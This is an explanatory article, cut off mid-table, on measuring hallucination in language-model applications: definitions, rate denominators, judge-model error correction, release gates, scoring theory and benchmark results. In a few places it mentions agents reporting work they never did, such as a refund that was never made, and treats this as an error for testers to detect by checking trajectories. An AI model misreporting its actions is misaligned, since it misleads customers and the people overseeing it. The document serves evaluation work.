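# Testing language-model applications for hallucination and using the results to decide on release

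## What counts as a hallucination and what a test for it consists of

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build these models into applications that answer customers, write software and carry out tasks with tools. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the material the system received. Typical examples are an invented court decision, a nonexistent software package, and a report of a refund that the system never made. Some computer scientists dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, but it remains in use, and its technical meaning does not imply perception.

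People deciding whether to release an application will want to know how often it hallucinates. Testers usually report this as a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows which errors they counted, what system they tested, and out of what total.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality means that an output agrees with facts about the world. Faithfulness, also called groundedness, means that it agrees with the documents, instructions or tool results the system received. An output can have one of these properties without the other.

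Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's policy documents. For each question, a search component retrieves a few passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but nobody replaces the old document. When a customer later asks how long the return period is, the assistant answers "30 days", which is faithful to the document but false. Another customer asks whether the warehouse takes returns on Saturdays. The assistant answers "yes", which is true but unsupported, because no document mentions Saturdays.

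Both are hallucinations, but they need different remedies. The return period needs a new document. The Saturday answer was right by luck, and the next guess may be wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often such guesses were right in an older generation of systems. Annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one. Most of these spans added material from outside the article, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. One of the correct additions was the year 2016, which a model supplied for a London mayoral election that the article had left undated. The team was willing to accept true additions if they improved the summary. A retailer has less reason to accept them, since it may have to honour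 what its assistant tells a customer.

Research groups define hallucination differently. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, counts credible output that is either factually wrong or unfaithful to its context, which is close to the definition above. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for limiting the term to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Under their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. If a document places the 2024 games on Mars and the model is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is factually correct. They argue that hallucination and factual error need separate benchmarks and remedies. For example, abstention,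 where a system declines to answer or states that it does not know, prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge.

That split is sensible for people who develop models, but it suits a release decision less well. Under it, the assistant's "30 days" would not count as a hallucination, yet the customer who sends a coat back on day 20 still loses the refund. The terminology has also changed. Maynez and colleagues use "extrinsic hallucination" for content from outside the source document, while Bang and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with the training data, so two benchmarks can use the same label but measure different errors.

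*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain these disagreements. In its opening example, a model is given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. In the paper's account, the verdict depends on choices that testers often leave unstated: a reference that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that reference the model can see), and a rule for conflicts between sources. Given these choices, each claim, the smallest statement that can be checked by itself, is true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

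For the retailer, the reference could be the stored documents or the policy actually in force, and the "30 days" answer is correct under only one of them. A careful tester would check against both. The tester also has to decide how to count unknown claims. Liu and colleagues do not count them as hallucinations, but an assistant that may speak only from company documents should not make unsupported claims, so here they should count as errors.

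The same scheme covers agents, systems that act through tools over many steps. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent hallucinates about a payment page by announcing that it will click the "Submit" button when the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that reads the page correctly but chooses a poor action has made a planning error, which also matters for release but should be counted separately. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat agent hallucinations as failures of faithfulness and look for them in plans, tool calls and the reading of tool results.

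### The parts of a test

A test begins with its cases, the questions or tasks given to the system. Test writers often choose hard ones on purpose. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the AI company OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). This helps to separate strong models from weak ones, but it makes the set a poor guide to how often a model errs on ordinary questions. A change of cases can also be mistaken for a change in the models. Most models' scores fell when the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its knowledge test to make *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, though the models were the same. Reference answers also contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA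 is faulty, so it can hardly be used to tell whether a system errs on 1% of questions or 2%.

Most test cases for the policy assistant should be real customer questions. The retailer should add some that the documents do not answer, some on which two documents disagree, and some about things that do not exist, such as a lifetime guarantee it never offered. Without these, the retailer will learn little about whether the assistant abstains when it should.

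Testers then run the cases through the whole system, meaning the model with its prompt, tools and retrieval (the search component and the documents behind it). The resulting hallucination rate applies to that combination. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version of the same kind of test, found near-perfect performance once models could use tools, and therefore recommends the test only for measuring what a model can recall unaided. Changing the prompt alone can also change the rate. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and required an answer, the models chose a wrong option on 13.1% of questions on average. Another procedure had each model list the information it needed, rate its confidence in each item, and abstain if the mean fell below 0.90. With that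 procedure, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions. A retailer that adds its own prompt and search component to a model therefore can't assume that the model's published rate applies to the retailer's system.

A checker is any automated procedure that labels an output or claim as hallucinated or not. It can be a database lookup, a list of phrases, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades the output. Testers score a checker against reference labels, usually verdicts from people. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the judge model on two. But those answers are short and each question has one right answer, and a three-paragraph explanation of a returns policy is harder to grade. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care agents, uses a simpler checker that recognises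 refusals by matching common phrases, so it could label a refusal in unusual words as a hallucination.

The tester must also choose a unit to count. The unit may be a claim, a response, a complete agent run, or a mention of a package in generated code, which is a hallucination if the public registry does not contain that package. If an answer makes five claims and one is false, its hallucination rate is 20% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by response. Longer answers also tend to raise the rate per response. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

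*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, reports the share of runs with at least one hallucination. This share doesn't show how bad each run was, because a run with one kind of hallucination counts the same as a run with ten. The benchmark therefore also reports a density, the number of kinds of hallucination that occurred in a run divided by the number that could have occurred.

Claims need their own grading rules, especially when they are hedged. Liu and colleagues want "X is likely true" to be distinguished from "X is true". The SimpleQA grader marks an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even when the answer is hedged. SimpleQA's stricter rule seems right for a return deadline, since a customer may well act on "I think it is 30 days".

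### The total

A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated units divided by some total, and at least three totals are in common use. Suppose the policy assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 500 correctly and 21 wrongly, and abstains on 479, while a second assistant receives the same questions, answers 950 correctly and 21 wrongly, and abstains on 29.

| Wrong answers as a share of | First assistant | Second assistant |
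|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21 / 1,000 = 2.1% | 21 / 1,000 = 2.1% |
| attempted questions | 21 / 521 = 4.0% | 21 / 971 = 2.2% |
| questions not answered correctly | 21 / 500 = 4.2% | 21 / 50 = 42% |

Published work uses every row of the table. Şenol uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and also reports them as a share of attempted questions. Wei and colleagues report the percentage correct among attempted questions, which is 100% minus the attempted-question rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly correctly. Artificial Analysis uses this last kind of rate, and the lowest on its current page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Of every 100 questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 4.

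Dividing by the number of questions not answered correctly gives a fair measure of what a model does when it lacks the answer, but a poor measure of how many customers the retailer will mislead. Both assistants in the table misled 21 people, yet the one with the 42% rate helped nearly twice as many people as the other.

A hallucination rate measured as a share of all questions can also depend heavily on how often the model abstains. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' knowledge, two models each got 38.80% of the items right, yet one hallucinated on 30.00% and the other on 58.67%. The first abstained on about 31% of items and the second on fewer than 3%.

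The choice of formula sometimes hardly affects comparisons. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how well models identify who wrote academic papers, computed its rate in three ways. The results correlated above 0.98 and ranked the academic fields identically. But even when rankings stay the same, the formula can determine whether an application meets a fixed limit. Under a rule that allows "at most 3%", the first assistant passes on one row of the table and fails on the other two. The simplest protection is to publish the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate all three rates.

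### When the checker errs

All of this assumes that the 21 wrong answers really are the wrong ones. Two quantities describe how far a checker deserves that trust. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. Take 1,000 answers for which the retailer has both human verdicts and a checker's labels (the numbers are again invented):

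| | Hallucinated, by human verdict | Sound, by human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 32 | 48 |
| Checker does not flag | 8 | 912 |

The checker's sensitivity is 32 out of 40, or 80%, and its specificity is 912 out of 960, or 95%. It flags 80 answers, which suggests a hallucination rate of 8% when the true rate is 4%, and 48 of those flags are false alarms. When hallucinations are rare, even a small error rate on the many sound answers can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

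If the retailer knows both quantities, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.04. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, with sensitivity and specificity estimated on a sample that people have labelled. The paper treats "correct" as the outcome to be detected, so its sensitivity is the specificity used above, and vice versa.

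The correction formula does not help when a checker misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge model that screened the conversations of transaction agents in live use. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With zero flags, the formula gives an estimate of zero defects or fewer.

Reviewers can't measure a checker's sensitivity from flagged outputs alone, because the hallucinations it missed are all among the unflagged ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts therefore also examined 100 claims that the checker had accepted. They drew 11 of these from a small group that a judge model disputed, and weighted the results for disputed and undisputed claims by the size of each group. Pooling the results without weights would have overstated the miss rate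 about threefold.

### Before release and in use

Testing before release runs a fixed version of the application on chosen cases with reference labels, and no customer is exposed to the errors. However, the retailer has to guess what customers will ask. Monitoring after release uses customers' real questions, but these arrive without reference labels, and someone may have relied on a false answer by the time a reviewer finds it. Monitoring can also catch changes that came after the test. Policies change, and the model may too. Şenol notes that the name of a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers, does not necessarily identify a fixed version.

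A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that determines which results allow a version to go into use. (A checker that screens single outputs in live use is sometimes also called a gate, but a release gate applies to the whole version.) The retailer might require that, on 1,000 questions, at most five responses misstate a price, a deadline or a right to a refund, and that the assistant answer at least 80% of the questions its documents cover. It should write these limits down before testing, because a team that has already seen twelve errors will be tempted to accept twelve. The second requirement is needed because an assistant can easily avoid errors by declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. A real gate would also need confidence bounds, since five errors in one sample may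 be due to chance.

Judging whether a gate of this kind can be trusted takes several kinds of evidence. Theory helps explain why some errors are to be expected and whether common scoring rules encourage models to guess. Benchmark experiments compare systems on the same cases, and experiments on checkers measure the sensitivity and specificity that any automated count relies on. For generated code, a tester can check a public registry to see whether a package exists. For agents, a tester can use the trajectory (the full record of a run, with its plans, tool calls, tool results and final report) to compare the work an agent reported with the work it did. Audits, court records and incident reports show which hallucinations reached people and what harm they did, but seldom how many sound outputs there were for each bad one. Surveys and organisations' published documents provide evidence of how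 organisations currently decide on release.

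## Theory: why some errors are expected and how scoring rules encourage guessing

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a base model to a very large body of text, so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and, among other things, to avoid confident falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that errors survive post-training because the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. The first argument is a theorem. The second combines simple arithmetic with a claim about how companies develop and choose models, and that claim is harder to establish. Three of the four authors work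 or have worked at OpenAI.

### From writing text to classifying it

The theorem connects writing text with judging whether a given text is valid. Computer scientists have studied such judgments for decades and know a good deal about when they go wrong.

Take all the plausible texts of some kind, and split them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is a sample from a source that contains only valid texts. Now imagine an exam in which half the items come from that source and half are errors picked at random. A language model can sit this exam, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as judged valid, and otherwise as judged an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

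generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generative error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ measures calibration, which is explained below.

The factor of 2 arises because each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the exam contains it. The model can also reject valid texts. These may be common in the source, but the model gives them a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model gives all the texts it rejects, valid or not, about as much probability as a group as the source does, so the rest of that probability must be on errors.

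Suppose, for example, that the training sample missed one person's birthday and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. This is correct for every date except the true one, which makes up half the exam, so the misclassification rate is 50%. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

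A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes it. That condition uses δ, the difference between the probability that the model gives to the texts it rates highly and the probability that the source gives to the same texts. If the source states a date nine times in ten and "I don't know" once in ten, a model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9. The bound is then negative, so it places no limit on how low the model's error rate can be.

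Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of the high-rated texts up or down would reduce the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the article, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

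The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, while companies usually build applications on post-trained ones. In a talk that shares the preprint's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

### Facts that appear once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how often the model would misclassify. Kalai and colleagues derive this rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, nobody can infer one person's birthday from other people's.

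The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), starts from the observation that training cannot depend on answers that were not in the training sample. The right answers to those unseen questions can therefore be treated as if they were picked after training finished. On those questions, the model can do no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is one half. Doubling this gives an error rate close to 100% on facts missing from the sample.

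Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once in the sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. A base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts should therefore be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

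The "at least 20%" figure leaves out some corrections. For birthdays, the full bound subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, and δ. Even if δ is zero, the 20% falls to about 8% with a million examples, but only to about 19% with a billion. The bound can't be raised much, because the supplement constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is, up to a similar correction, no higher than the share of facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

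The result gives a minimum for one kind of error. For the capitals of countries, which training text mentions repeatedly, the minimum is zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though people mention most publications more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. A model can also be badly suited to a task. In ten trials reported in the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

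### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it doesn't know. However, most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4, lower than the 5 or 6 that a fair answer containing hallucinations could score.

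The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

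How large should the deduction be? Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p)L

on average. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

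If a model is 60% confident in an answer, guessing earns an expected 0.6 points under plain accuracy scoring. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the expected score for guessing is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty L | Average value of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

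(The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) Testers can get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. The two schemes rank strategies identically, and Kalai and colleagues used the second in their experiment because they found it easier to explain.

### The open-rubric experiment

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams have done it. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. They call a question "open rubric" if it states how errors and abstentions will be scored, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. With a closed rubric, a model that abstains more and one that guesses more may each suit some use, so a tester who picks the penalty afterwards favours one of them arbitrarily.

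They tried both kinds of question on four frontier models in February 2026, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple mitigation in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. Each cell below shows the mean score without the mitigation and then with it.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
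|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With closed questions and no penalty, the mitigation reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's score, so a company that chose versions by accuracy would have rejected it. With open questions, it raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. In all cases but one, the models responded to the stated stakes by abstaining more as the threshold rose.

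They still answered too often. Without the mitigation, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means the model was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it answered, although each question included an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident.

The gain from open questions at zero penalty is less clear than the table suggests. Since abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, Kalai and colleagues changed the mitigation so that the model picked the better of its two answers. The open and closed conditions therefore differ in both wording and procedure, and picking the better answer might have raised accuracy with closed questions too. The column for closed questions with a penalty of 1 shows that a penalty alone is enough to make the mitigation worthwhile.

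Stating the scoring rule seems to make scores easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so its lower score partly reflected caution. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%.

The experiment shows only which scoring rules would favour one particular mitigation. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would hallucinate less if developers adopted open rubrics, because developers use benchmark scores when they choose data, methods and models. That is plausible but untested here.

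Kalai and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed questions better resemble ordinary use. A company can partly address this by putting the threshold in the application's standing instructions, which the preprint allows for. The second is that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining ignores how serious an error is and how a model hedges. A policy assistant does more damage by misstating a refund deadline than by misstating a shop's opening year, but a single penalty treats the two errors alike.

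### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

If we list all the models in some large class, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions, we can define the "truth" so that every model is wrong somewhere. The right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. If the right answer to each question has to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) takes a similar approach to models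 that choose among answers at random, and measures hallucination by the probability they give to incorrect outputs.

Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. It allows the truth to be any computable function, including one built specifically to contradict the models, whereas a real source of truth such as a returns policy isn't written to do that. It also assumes that the model learns only from pairs of questions and answers and eventually has to answer a question it hasn't seen. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that draws on external knowledge such as a database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They still conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in real-world models, and that models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids.

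Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the result but dispute its practical importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model gets the first 20 questions right and every later one wrong, users encounter an error only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired if something is known in advance about the length of the inputs. They conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble in practice result from the data or the algorithm.

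This is a better guide for a release decision, which depends on how often errors occur, but a developer can't tell from it whether their data are enough. The result on birthdays covers that situation, where the training text is finite and many facts appear in it only once. The two results are compatible, since Kalai and colleagues also expect no falsehoods from a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free data.

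The preprint responds more directly to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This refutes the claim for systems that may abstain, though such a program would be of little use as a general assistant. The preprint also cites work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, who show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A company therefore has to decide how much usefulness it will give up for fewer errors. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, still describes hallucination as "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

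### Using the theory in a test

A tester can use the penalty formula to combine the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions into a single score. Suppose the retailer decides that its policy assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A wrong answer then loses 9 points, so a version that gives 900 correct answers, makes 50 errors and abstains 50 times on 1,000 questions scores 900 − 450 = 450. A version that gives 850 correct answers, makes 20 errors and abstains 130 times scores 850 − 180 = 670, despite its lower accuracy. The retailer can also test the assistant with several different thresholds in its instructions and check whether the share of its answers that are correct stays above each one.

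The theory also suggests where to look for errors. The retailer should include questions about details that appear in only one place and follow no pattern, such as the warranty period for a discontinued kettle.

The retailer can't use the bound to predict how often the assistant will hallucinate, because it doesn't know how often each fact appeared in the model's training text, and post-training will have changed the calibration that the bound relies on. If the assistant's search component finds the current returns policy, it hardly matters whether the model saw that policy once in training or never, but the model may still misread it. If the search finds nothing useful, scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess. An agent can also report a refund that it never made, and counting facts in the training text would not predict how often that happens.

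## Benchmark experiments on generated text

Theory can't predict how often a particular system will hallucinate, so testers have to measure it. The best-known measurements come from public benchmarks, which test many models on the same cases. The reported hallucination rates range from a few percent to well over half, and a single model can appear near both ends. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026) reported a rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience. The same model's rate was 17.1% on the hardest cases in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks output against artificial worlds whose contents are fully known.

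Part of that gap exists because the 86% excludes every question that GPT-5.5 answered correctly. The rest comes from differences in the task, the checker and the unit.

### Short questions answered from memory

Without web search, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered 37% to 71% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. The questions are much easier for a model that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for a reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search. This is close to the highest possible score because the answer key contains mistakes.

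A system can also give the right answer but cite a page that doesn't support it. For the *New York Times*, the startup Oumi put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google shows above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% in October to 91% in February, after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to about 40%.

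Google objected, fairly, that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so a 9% error rate on them is probably higher than the rate on ordinary searches. Oumi also relied on its own checking model, which can make mistakes. But these objections do little to explain why support got worse between two rounds that used the same questions.

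AA-Omniscience is harder. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues explain that a language-model agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The benchmark's hallucination rate, described earlier, is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly.

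A news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), attributes that figure to an update of 7 November. On 1 November, Artificial Analysis's page for the benchmark listed Carbon at 11%. The lowest rate on the page was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had launched two weeks before Carbon. Voss may have seen newer data or confused the two models. Either way, it is wrong to say that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", because the rate excludes every question the model answered correctly.

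The published scores make it possible to estimate how often Carbon was wrong overall. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Carbon's net score is 54, so if c is the share of questions it answered correctly,

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which makes c about 0.59. Carbon therefore answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% incorrectly, which is about 69% of the questions it didn't get right.

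Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses L points, Carbon scores higher whenever L is above roughly 0.54. A retailer that has to honour wrong answers about refunds would choose Carbon, while a researcher who looks up every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score. Argon had a lower hallucination rate but was not among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

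A model that can answer few questions correctly can still achieve a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's page, at 1%. Conversely, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

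Contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data, could make any of these scores too favourable. Artificial Analysis checks for it by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. If models had memorised the published answers, their public scores should have been higher. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, addresses contamination by generating new test questions for each evaluation.

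### Answers tied to a supplied document

Hallucination rates are much lower when the model is given the facts. Since 2023, the software company Vectara has run a leaderboard that tests models on summarising supplied documents. A checking model called HHEM labels each summary as consistent with its document or not, and a model's rate is the share of its summaries labelled inconsistent. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* lists HHEM-2.3 as the current checker and says the leaderboard covers more than 100 models. For July 2026, Voss gives rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, an older and smaller model hallucinated less than a newer flagship. That would be less surprising here than on a memory test, because summarising a document takes little knowledge of the world.

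Scores from different years of this leaderboard are not comparable, because a change in the documents or the checker can change a model's published rate even when the model stays the same. Vectara has replaced the original documents with a set that it describes as larger and significantly more challenging. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that Vectara developed FaithJudge because of limitations in existing detection methods. FaithJudge is a judge model that receives human-labelled examples of hallucinations. It has its own leaderboard, which covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries.

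Google's FACTS benchmarks also include answers tied to a document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the benchmark and also has the top-ranked model. Google keeps part of the test private, which makes it harder to tune a model to known questions, and accepts models from other companies, but it still has the advantage of choosing what to test.

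This design is the closest to the retailer's policy assistant, which also answers from documents, but a summarisation test always supplies the right document. The assistant's search component may return last year's returns policy or nothing relevant. The assistant should then say so, but even a model that is excellent at summarising can guess instead.

### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay difficult even when models can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. One medical question asks how a class of cancer drugs works, what the drugs typically target, and how this affects their use. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

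The checker extracts claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and, where possible, reads its full text. It then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper as evidence that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says the test's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

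The total includes only claims that the checker could extract and verify, so an abstention that makes no claims adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. Programming answers rarely cite sources and are scored as whole responses. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one invented package, import or function call. The four-subject average in the table therefore combines per-claim and per-response rates.

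| Hallucination rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
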